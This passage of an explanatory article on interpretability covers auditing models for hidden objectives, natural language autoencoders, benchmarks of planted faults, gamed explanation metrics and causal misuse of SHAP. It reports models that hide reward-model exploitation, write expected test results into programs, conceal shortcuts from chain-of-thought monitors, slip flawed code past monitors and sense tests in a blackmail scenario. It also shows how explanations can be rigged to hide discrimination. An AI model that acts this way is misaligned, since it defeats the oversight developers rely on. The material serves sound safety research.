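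The contribution of the sparse autoencoders is less clear. Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected almost 200 of the features it activated before one led to the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as the query for a semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to the query. One of the invented documents came 20th. The search used a small separate model and required no access to the model under investigation.

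Team 1's time of 1.5 hours also makes the method look better than it should, because it is the best individual result from a larger group. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, and the organisers split them after this researcher had solved the problem before most of the other members were awake.

In the later analysis, the sparse autoencoders had one advantage over semantic search. Researchers could use them to get from an example of odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, to the feature for reward-model errors, while semantic search usually failed with such examples. But these researchers already knew what they were looking for, and Marks and colleagues call for more blind tests.

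### Turning activations into text

The successful teams all relied on training texts that stated the secret, but a real fault may have no such texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that investigators can use without them. One language model reads an activation and writes a description of it, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error.

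Both models start as copies of the model being studied, but the second has only the earlier layers. They first train on summaries written by another Claude model, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first model for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

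Training does not directly reward true statements, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about a Korean dynasty, for example, a description might name a historical source that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true.

To test the tool, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 automatically investigate the model from the auditing game. They trained the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, Claude found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a real gain on a hard task, but at least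 85% of attempts with the new tool still failed.

When the investigator could search data from every stage of training, the new tool raised the success rate. When it could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search worked well and the tool did not help. Search was less successful with the complete data because the investigator spent most of its effort on the later stages. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

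The test favoured the new tool in two ways. First, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not reward models. An investigator facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. Second, another Claude model graded the reports, and the researchers had changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They checked the grades against their own on 22 reports, so the change may well be fair, but it helps tools that produce this kind of evidence.

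The method also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so investigators can use it on only selected parts of a long conversation.

### When the model's own reason is missing or false

An interpretability tool can seem useful when asking the model would have worked as well. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by training models to give true reasons for their decisions, false reasons or none. Each of its 720 small language models makes yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule about some of ten named fields. In one example, the model decides to violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A model trained to give false reasons might instead cite the user's authorisation.

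For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions and tried to infer the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then applied the inferred rule to 90 other inputs. In some conditions, GPT-5.1 also received the reasons the model gave or the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's predictions matched the model's decisions.

| Extra information | Models with true reasons | Models trained without reasons | Models with false reasons |
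|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Input gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true and slightly reduced accuracy when they were false. Input gradients and relevance patching, a related way of scoring each field, improved the predictions by about three to six percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of one internal feature on another, gave no reliable benefit.

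Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Y is the model's decision on a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of decisions already observed, and V is the model's stated reason. The mutual information, I, measures how much W adds to what D, V and X already reveal about Y. If it is 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information), the tool can improve the best possible prediction by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the stated reason already reveals the whole rule, the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve that prediction.

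Most tools failed because their scores depended more on which field they were scoring than on whether the rule used it. Whether the rule used a field explained a further 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 19% for gradients, but at most about 2% for the other methods tested. Relevance patching helped more with identifying the right fields than with predicting decisions. For models trained without reasons, it raised a score for naming the right fields by 16.8 points but prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points, partly because a correct prediction often also requires the exact threshold.

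The gain depends on what else the investigator knows. With three observed decisions, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points for models that gave false reasons or none. With ten decisions, a simple program did almost as well without using the model's internals. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them, reaching 77.1% accuracy for models trained without reasons and 78.5% for those with false reasons. The program relied on the rule being a decision tree, which an investigator of a real model would not know.

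### Planted and natural faults

Researchers plant faults in models so that they can check whether an investigator finds them, but how they plant a fault affects how easy it is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. Their automated investigator did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Hidden behaviour was harder to uncover when models had learned it from demonstrations rather than synthetic documents, and when they had been trained more strongly not to confess. The model in Anthropic's auditing game learned about its errors from synthetic documents, so investigators may do worse on faults with other origins.

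Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before anything in the question plausibly hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. But no one tried to find the cause without the tool, and a search for prompts and answers in different languages might have found the same examples.

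## What happens when the explanation itself becomes the target?

The descriptions that mentioned Russian were useful partly because nobody had trained Claude to make its activations look harmless. But developers often optimise explanations. Researchers choose between explanation methods by their benchmark scores, and companies that train language models can penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Either practice can make the explanation look better while the model stays the same or gets worse.

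### Two scores for faithfulness

A researcher can test an explanation of a text classifier by removing the words it marks as important and running the classifier again. Dembinsky and colleagues used a similar test on images. ERASER, a 2019 benchmark for language tasks, builds two scores on this idea. In the notation of Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, they are:

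comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x∖e)

sufficiency = f(ŷ | e) − f(ŷ | x)

Here x is the full text, e is the set of marked words and x∖e is the text without them. The classifier predicts the label ŷ for the full text, and f is its confidence, the probability it gives to that label. Comprehensiveness is high if removing the marked words lowers the classifier's confidence. Sufficiency is high if its confidence is at least as high with the marked words alone as with the full text. ERASER defines sufficiency with the opposite sign.

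Suppose a classifier labels the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." positive with a confidence of 0.7. Removing the marked words lowers its confidence to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the marked words alone give a confidence of 0.8, sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

Both scores depend on how the classifier treats texts that nobody would write, such as a review with its main words cut out. The classifier can be accurate on ordinary reviews no matter how it treats these altered ones.

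### Higher scores from the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues used this freedom to build a wrapper that goes around an existing classifier. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only marked words or contains only the remaining words, and which label the classifier had predicted. For a complete text, the wrapper returns the classifier's own answer. For marked words it reports a confidence of 1 in the predicted label, and for the remaining words it reports 0. In the example, this gives:

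| | Classifier alone | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, full review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidence, marked words only | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Confidence, remaining words only | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Comprehensiveness is at most the model's confidence on the full review, here 0.7, and sufficiency is at most 1 minus that confidence, here 0.3. The two scores therefore add up to at most 1, and a wrapper with a perfect detector always reaches that limit.

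The researchers tested the wrapper with several explanation methods, each marking the highest-scoring 10% of words. Attention uses the weights the network gives to words, and integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. As a control, they also marked words at random. The table gives the results for film reviews.

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, alone | Comprehensiveness, wrapper | Sum of both scores, alone | Sum of both scores, wrapper |
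|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The classifier's accuracy on complete reviews did not change, and neither did the words that each method marked. With the wrapper, random words scored about twice as high as LIME did without it, even though they have nothing to do with how the classifier works. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised LIME's score from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the five datasets, by up to 1.5 points, probably because the detector sometimes mistook a complete text for a partial one.

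Comprehensiveness rose much more than sufficiency because it had more room to rise. Without the marked words, the original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average in its prediction for a film review, and the wrapper cut this to 1.6%. With only the marked words, the classifier was already 85.8% confident.

The scores allow this because confidence can fall for two reasons when words are removed. The missing words may have mattered to the prediction, or the remaining text may look strange to the classifier. Nobody would build such a wrapper by accident, but training a classifier to score well on ERASER would reward it for treating partial texts differently, and partial texts are easy to recognise.

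Explanations have the same weakness as their scores. LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model on artificially altered inputs. Hsia and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and others, who built a model that relied on a sensitive feature but behaved differently on such inputs, so the feature did not appear as the most important one. A firm could use this trick to hide discrimination.

### Attempts to repair the scores

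Hooker and others proposed removing the marked features from the training and test data and then retraining the model. The new model is trained on partial inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar, but the score now describes this model instead of the one the developer wanted to explain. Hase and others proposed including randomly masked copies of the examples in the original training. This avoids a second model but requires developers to change how they train the first. Hsia and colleagues object that making partial inputs familiar does not by itself show that the scores measure anything useful.

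EVAL-X, which Jethani and others introduced in 2021, applies random masking to a separate evaluator model. It is meant for systems in which one part selects a few words and another classifies the text from those words alone. The first part can do the classification itself and encode the label in its selection. For example, it might select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The second part can then predict the right label, even though the punctuation doesn't explain why a review is positive or negative.

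The evaluator learns to predict the true labels from randomly masked texts, so it should not be able to interpret such a code. If its accuracy on the selected words is more than 10% below the system's own, this suggests the words are a code.

Hsia and colleagues beat this test in two ways. In the first, they selected the words in the review that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier had predicted. This method used no information about how the classifier reached its prediction. The classifier was 92.5% accurate on film reviews. With one selected word, the evaluator's accuracy was 61.5%, which would have exposed the code. With ten words it was 83.7%, just inside the limit, and with 100 words it was 92.4%.

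The other method searches for words that make the evaluator predict the desired label. Someone with access to the evaluator needs only one word. To do this without access, the researchers trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes, which was enough to pass the test with 50 words or more.

Hsia and colleagues do not blame people for optimising a benchmark, since benchmarks exist to encourage that. But lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, required real advances in computer vision, while these scores could be raised without improving the explanations. They do not rule out a sound measure of explanation quality. In privacy research, several definitions failed before researchers arrived at differential privacy, which has a rigorous mathematical basis.

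### Why concealment can be easier than improvement

A wrapper is a deliberate trick, but ordinary training can produce a similar result because it strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, whether or not the developer intended it.

Suppose a language model earns 1 point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Proper solutions pass half the time, so they earn 0.5 points on average. A shortcut, such as writing the expected test results directly into the program, always passes. The developer adds a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and subtracts 0.7 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

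| What the model does | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task properly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the penalty, honest work gets a higher reward than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut still gets twice the reward of honest work. The silent shortcut may also be easier to learn, because a model that already takes shortcuts only has to leave out the sentence disclosing them, whereas solving more tasks properly requires new skill.

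If the monitor also checks the program and catches a silent shortcut with probability *q*, that shortcut earns 1 − 0.7*q* on average, which is less than honest work earns once *q* exceeds about 71%. A model that has to work out the shortcut in writing may also succeed less often when it stays silent. If its silent shortcuts succeeded only 40% of the time, it would do better to work honestly.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) collects evidence on both possibilities. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to cheat on coding tasks without making this obvious in its reasoning. Josh Levy pointed out in a comment that the monitor could not see the model's actions, so hiding the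 intention was probably the easiest way to avoid the penalty. The researchers had withheld the actions from the monitor to study the pressure on the reasoning separately.

Anthropic found that it was harder for a model to evade two monitors at once than one. Its researchers trained a model to get flawed code past a monitor that saw only the code, or past one that also saw the model's reasoning. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past either monitor alone, but when it faced both, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the second monitor. This suggests that developers should combine monitors with different weaknesses, although one experiment cannot show how far the protection extends.

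Kaufmann and colleagues predict when pressure on written reasoning will do harm by comparing the reward for the reasoning with the reward for the final output. If cheating raises the output reward but any mention of it lowers the reasoning reward, the two conflict, and training should make the reasoning less informative. If the two rewards are unrelated, the reasoning should remain as informative as before, and if they support each other, it should become more informative. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The rewards in the coding example conflict, but a reward for clear reasoning probably does not conflict with most tasks.

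### The Gemini training accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

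During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A team that watched only the wording would have seen a large improvement, even though the behaviour had become worse.

These percentages measure different things, so the 61% does not mean that the model took 61% fewer shortcuts openly. Almost two thirds of its shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning at the end. A monitor could still catch many of them, but the team could no longer treat reasoning that mentioned no shortcuts as good evidence that the model had taken none.

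Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that penalising the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the first run. The increase in shortcuts may have had another cause, because reinforcement learning tends to strengthen any shortcut that earns a reward.

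Google deliberately avoids such penalties. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its policy in a review of the report, *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* (2026). Google uses what its monitors find to make its training tasks harder to cheat on, but avoids using their outputs as a training signal. If a monitor finds that a task rewards a shortcut, engineers can repair the task so that the model gains nothing from taking the shortcut, whether or not it mentions doing so.

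Avoiding direct penalties does not remove the problem entirely. Mowshowitz thinks indirect pressure may be one reason written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, along with models' growing ability to solve problems without it. Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

### The case for an untouched test

When written reasoning is incomplete, activations can provide a second source of evidence. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes a staged scenario from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But when the researchers used natural language autoencoders to describe its activations,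 the descriptions included "safety evaluation context".

In ten of 16 evaluations, these descriptions of the model's activations indicated more than 5% of the time that the model was aware of being tested. In most of those ten, the model almost never mentioned this in its own words. The descriptions can contain invented details, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the activations still gave Anthropic reason to doubt that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

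Some researchers want to protect this source of evidence by never training on it. Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output. If they train on what an interpretability tool reveals about how the model reached that output, the model may learn to defeat the tool, and developers would then lose a way to notice when it misbehaves. Mowshowitz calls this "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, had made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

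*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a calculation that Matt MacDermott uses to support the position. Suppose a developer has 100 ideas for training a model, 90 of which would produce a misaligned model (one that pursues something other than what its developers want). The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

If the developer uses the test only to reject finished models, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead includes the test in the loss, the misaligned models may learn an easy way to pass it without becoming aligned. In that case all 100 models pass, so a passing model has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

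The second figure depends on the assumption that the test is easy to evade. If becoming aligned were the easiest way to pass, training on the test would help. The first figure has a weakness too, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training method until a model passes is also optimising for the test, though more slowly.

### The case for using internals in training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) replies that all training optimises some proxy. Developers already reward models for outputs that look good to a human or another model, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow outputs as a target but forbid activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it did the right thing for the right reason or only because it detected that it was being watched.

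Nanda also doubts that a test kept out of training is as useful as its defenders assume. He does not yet trust any lie detector for language models, and he considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments experimental. If such tools could have made the model safer, keeping them out of training gives up that benefit.

Bronson Schoen, commenting on the essay, answers that a developer who trains on outputs can still inspect the written reasoning, and then the activations behind it. After training on the activations, he says, the developer may have nothing left to inspect that training has not affected. Nanda responds that "activations" covers many kinds of evidence. If training defeats a simple linear probe, a more complex probe may still work, and so may an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

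Nanda worries about some designs more than others. If a developer calculates gradients through a probe, training has a direct way to make the model fool it. In reinforcement learning, the developer can instead use the probe's score as a reward, without those gradients. The developer can also keep the probe fixed or retrain it every hundred steps or so as the model changes. Retraining would probably make the method more effective, but Nanda fears it would eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stayed fixed, a new probe trained afterwards could probably still read the model.

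Even these judgements are guesses. One commenter expects reinforcement learning against a probe to be worse than training with gradients through it, because reinforcement learning may teach the model to evade other probes as well, while gradients may defeat only that one. Another comment compares probes with reward models, which are also often simple functions of a network's last layer. Developers have trained against reward models for years without obvious damage to interpretability, but a reward model usually uses its own activations, not those of the model being trained.

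Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) argues that the method works if it does not oppose what the training data teach. In its example, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate language. Sparse autoencoder features show that the model is learning both maths and pirate speech, but the developer wants only maths. Simply removing the pirate direction from the gradient eventually fails, because pirate speech still lowers the training loss and the model learns another way to represent it.

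Concept ablation fine-tuning also blocks a direction, but it worked for models trained on insecure code, perhaps because writing such code doesn't require malicious answers to other questions. Nanda explains that an intervention has to be very robust if evading it is the only way to do well on the task. If the model has another good way to fit the data, the intervention only has to put the unwanted way at a disadvantage. By this reasoning, using internals is safest when the model can fit the data well without the fault, and riskiest when the reward itself favours the fault, as in the coding example.

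Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools are fast enough to use throughout training. The developer would save slower tools, such as activation oracles and automated investigators, for checking the finished model. Goodfire acknowledges that this solution is hypothetical and needs extensive testing before anyone uses it on a leading model. Many interpretability tools also share assumptions about how networks represent information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several.

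Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a middle position. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he agrees that the straightforward method is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. But he believes the human brain does something similar when we feel compassion for a distant friend, since what we believe about the friend affects what we find rewarding.

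In Byrnes's simplified account, the brain keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts and updates them differently. An artificial system with the same structure could read a thought from the part that holds beliefs and use it to set the reward. The reward would change only the desires, so training could not directly disguise the beliefs. Current language models do not have this separation. Byrnes later noted a weakness in the design. If the system happens to find a deceptive plan that does not trigger the detector, the reward can still reinforce that plan.

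### Results that would settle the dispute

Nanda lists several open questions that experiments could answer. The experiments require models with a known fault, so that researchers can measure the fault without relying on the probe used in training.

| Experiment after training against a probe | Result that favours an untouched test | Result that favours training on internals |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the behaviour directly | The fault persists although the probe no longer detects it | The fault becomes rarer, as the probe indicates |
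| Train a new probe on the finished model | The new probe misses the remaining faults | The new probe works about as well as before |
| Use a different kind of tool, such as an activation oracle | It misses the same faults | It still finds them |
| Repeat the training without gradients through the probe | The model evades the probe just as easily | Evasion becomes much rarer |
| Compare with training on outputs alone | Output training works equally well | Internals correct faults that output training leaves |

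The evidence so far is mixed. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by the research group FAR, found that training a model against a deception detector can make the model honest, but can also lead it to hide its deception.

Goodfire reports a more encouraging result from its work on hallucinations, where the probe could still detect false claims in the trained model. This is useful evidence on whether probes still work after training, but weaker evidence about designs in which the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, because Goodfire's reward probe read a frozen copy. False claims are also easier to check independently than hidden motives, for which the activations may be the best evidence available.

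The two sides also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Schoen expects companies to adopt any method that appears to stop cheating unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily demonstrate concealment if it occurs, but wants them also to show either that the method fails to correct the behaviour or that it disables a tool developers really need.

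He expects there to be some time to do this research, because adding probes to leading companies' training systems would be difficult and the companies would do it only if the gains were large. One commenter disagrees and estimates that adding them would take a few days at most.

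## Can an explanation tell a business what to change?

Managers often read an explanation of a model as advice, but the advice can be wrong even when the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful. If a churn model relies on the number of support calls, for example, a manager might try to change how often customers call. That is an attempt to change what customers do, whereas dropping the feature would change only the model.

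### Predicting renewals and causing them

Suppose a company has 1,000 subscribers. Of these, 400 are heavy users, 90% of whom renew, and 600 are light users, 50% of whom renew. Half the heavy users and a tenth of the light users report bugs. Reporting a bug does not affect whether a user renews.

| Subscribers | Number | Renewals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who report bugs | 200 | 180 | 90% |
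| Heavy users who don't | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Light users who report bugs | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Light users who don't | 540 | 270 | 50% |

Altogether, 210 of the 260 people who report bugs renew, or 80.8%, compared with 450 of the other 740, or 60.8%. A model without usage data will correctly predict both rates. The average is 66%, so an attribution gives bug reports a contribution of +14.8 points for people who report them and −5.2 points for everyone else, a difference of 20 points. This explanation is faithful because the model relies on bug reports.

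If a manager then persuaded every subscriber to report a bug, the model would predict 808 renewals. The company would still get 660, because nobody would use the product more. Usage is a confounder, meaning it affects both the feature and the outcome. If an analyst with usage data compares heavy users only with other heavy users, and light users only with other light users, the 20 points disappear.

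### The example in SHAP's own documentation

The SHAP package's documentation contains a similar warning. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 subscribers, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained a model to predict renewals from eight features and compared its SHAP values with those effects.

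| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | No real difference |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | The model gives some of the credit to "interactions", which sales calls produce |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None | The company spends more on active users and after recent upgrades |
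| Bugs reported | Positive | None | People who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Sales staff give larger discounts to people who seem to need the product less |

The remedy depends on the reason. For sales calls, the analyst can leave interactions out of the model. For advertising, the data include both confounders, so the analyst can adjust for them with a method called double machine learning. One model predicts advertising spend from the other features, and another predicts renewal from the same features. The analyst then checks whether the two models' prediction errors are related. In the simulation, this correctly gave no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

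The same steps work for the 1,000 subscribers if the company records usage. The first model predicts that half the heavy users and a tenth of the light users will report bugs. The second predicts that 90% of heavy users and 50% of light users will renew. In both groups, people who report bugs renew as often as the second model predicts, so the estimated effect of reporting is zero.

Double machine learning wrongly estimated that discounts had a large negative effect, because nobody had recorded how much each customer needed the product and the method could not adjust for it. Dillon and colleagues say that only some form of randomisation can solve this problem, such as giving discounts to randomly chosen customers. When a full experiment is impossible, a company can sometimes randomise encouragement instead, for example by emailing a random group of customers to suggest they try a feature.

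An analyst also has to decide which features to adjust for, and can't do so from the data alone. Adjusting for a consequence of the action, such as the interactions that follow a sales call, hides part of the action's effect, while failing to adjust for a confounder creates a spurious effect. Dillon and colleagues consider adjusting the safer choice when the analyst is unsure.

### Explanations as findings in business research

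Researchers make this mistake too. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) found more than 700 business research papers that cited SHAP or LIME, and examined 150 that used one of the methods to explain a model. Of these, 63 (42%) presented the explanations as facts about the world, and another 15% used ambiguous language. About three quarters of the 63 appeared in leading journals. In one of the papers, Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023) take SHAP explanations to show what makes hotel guests satisfied, and advise managers to plan their services accordingly.

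Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether the two methods recover a known relationship. They invented 5,000 loan applicants and a simple linear rule for approving them, and trained a neural network that predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy. For 100 applicants, they checked whether the features' scores had the right signs and ranked the features in the right order. SHAP did no better than random numbers on either test, and LIME did better than SHAP. For one married applicant, SHAP gave marriage a negative score, although being married raised the chance of approval under the rule.

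Part of the reason is that a SHAP value depends on how far a customer is from the average. In the churn formula from the first section, it is the coefficient times that distance, so a customer with no late payments gets a contribution of 0.30 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15. The contribution is negative because this customer has fewer late payments than average, not because late payments reduce churn.

Dividing the contribution by the distance from the average recovers the coefficient: −0.15 ÷ −0.5 = 0.30. On the loan data, this correction raised the average correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one from about 0 to about 0.6. Comparing raw signs is a harsh test of SHAP, since an analyst can see the direction of the slope by plotting the contributions against the feature's values, as Dillon and colleagues did. But some papers in the review interpreted the sign on its own.

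The problem also occurred outside the loan data. Ragodos and colleagues generated 100 more datasets under near-ideal conditions, with independent features, no noise and a linear rule. The models were 82% to 99% accurate, but with more than 20 features, SHAP generally got the sign right less than half the time, and LIME did little better than chance. When there are many features, many different rules can produce similar predictions, and the one a model learns may differ from the true rule.

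Several corrections helped, including averaging LIME's explanations over multiple models, but none made the explanations reliable. Even a perfect correction would not have helped the manager with the bug reports. Ragodos and colleagues tested whether explanations recover the association between a feature and the outcome. Without usage data, that association really is 20 points, so a perfectly corrected explanation would still show 20 points.

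### Partial dependence plots and impossible customers

Managers may also see a partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw the point for age 20, the software sets every customer's age to 20, leaves the other features as they are and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for each of the other ages. If age is correlated with another feature, many of the altered records contain combinations of features that are rare among real people.

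Huang and Hooker, writing for the Wharton business school in 2026, explain how an insurer could use this to hide discrimination. Suppose the insurer has 500 drivers aged 20 with 2 years' experience and 500 aged 60 with 40 years' experience. The table shows the probability of a claim under two models.

| Driver | Real customers | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, 2 years' experience | 500 | 20% | 20% |
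| Age 60, 40 years' experience | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| Age 20, 40 years' experience | 0 | 18% | 5% |
| Age 60, 2 years' experience | 0 | 12% | 15% |
| *Plotted value at age 20* | | 19% | 12.5% |
| *Plotted value at age 60* | | 11% | 12.5% |

Huang and Hooker's article draws on *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Interpretability*, a 2025 paper they wrote with Xin. After they modified a model that predicted insurance claims, its plot for driver age looked neutral, while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same. The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built around a text classifier also exploited the freedom to change a model's explanations while largely preserving its predictions on real data.

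The plot can mislead even if nobody tampers with the model. The original model's training data included no 20-year-old with 40 years' experience, so its 18% prediction for such a driver is a guess, yet it gets half the weight in the plotted value at age 20. Huang and Hooker recommend checking a model's predictions for real groups of customers. In this example, that check would reveal the gap between 20% and 10% under both models. It would not show whether youth or inexperience causes the claims, because no driver in the data has one without the other.

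### A sensible action that backfired

A business can rarely change a feature directly. It can make a call, send a message or cut a price, and each of these may have other effects. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a South American phone company that decided to recommend better plans to its customers. The reasoning seemed sound, because earlier research had linked overspending on a phone plan to churn.

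The experiment included 64,147 customers who would have paid less on a plan with a higher fixed fee. The company called a randomly chosen 54,089 of them to recommend such a plan and offer extra credit for switching. It did not contact the other 10,058. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the group it called left the company, compared with 6.4% of the others. Only 828 people accepted the offer.

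Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the call disrupted the habit that had kept some customers from leaving and drew attention to how much they had been overspending. An explanation of a churn model could have correctly identified overspending as a warning sign, but it could not have predicted how customers would react to the call.

### Predicting the effect of an action

Uplift modelling predicts the effect of an action on each customer instead of the outcome. For a renewal offer, uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

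uplift(*x*) = P(renews | *x*, offer) − P(renews | *x*, no offer)

Here *x* stands for everything the company knows about the customer. The next table gives invented figures for three groups.

| Customers | Renewal without offer | Renewal with offer | Uplift | Extra renewals per 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 30% | 28% | −2 points | −20 |
| Occasional users | 60% | 72% | +12 points | +120 |
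| Regular users | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

If the company targets the customers most likely to leave, it sends the offer to inactive customers and loses 20 renewals. If it targets those most likely to renew, it pays for 1,000 offers and gains nothing. The occasional users are the best targets, although they are neither the most nor the least likely to leave.

Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the offer. As *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types* (2017) explains, companies therefore estimate uplift from experiments that assign the offer at random. The simplest method trains one model on customers who received the offer and another on those who did not, then subtracts one prediction from the other. But each model mainly learns what predicts renewal, so the pair can miss uplift that is small and follows a different pattern. Other methods model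 uplift directly, for example with decision trees that look for groups of customers with different uplift.

Sales teams face the same problem when they rank potential buyers. *To Avoid Wasting Money on Artificial Intelligence* (Siegel and Albert, INFORMS, 2023) describes a software company whose model picked out the top 10% of leads. Of these, 25% went on to buy, compared with 5% of all leads. The sales manager was determined to use the model, even though the sales staff had always given more attention to the leads they considered promising. The model may only have learned whom they already pursued. If so, the staff could not use it to find where more effort would increase sales.

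### Field evidence on uplift

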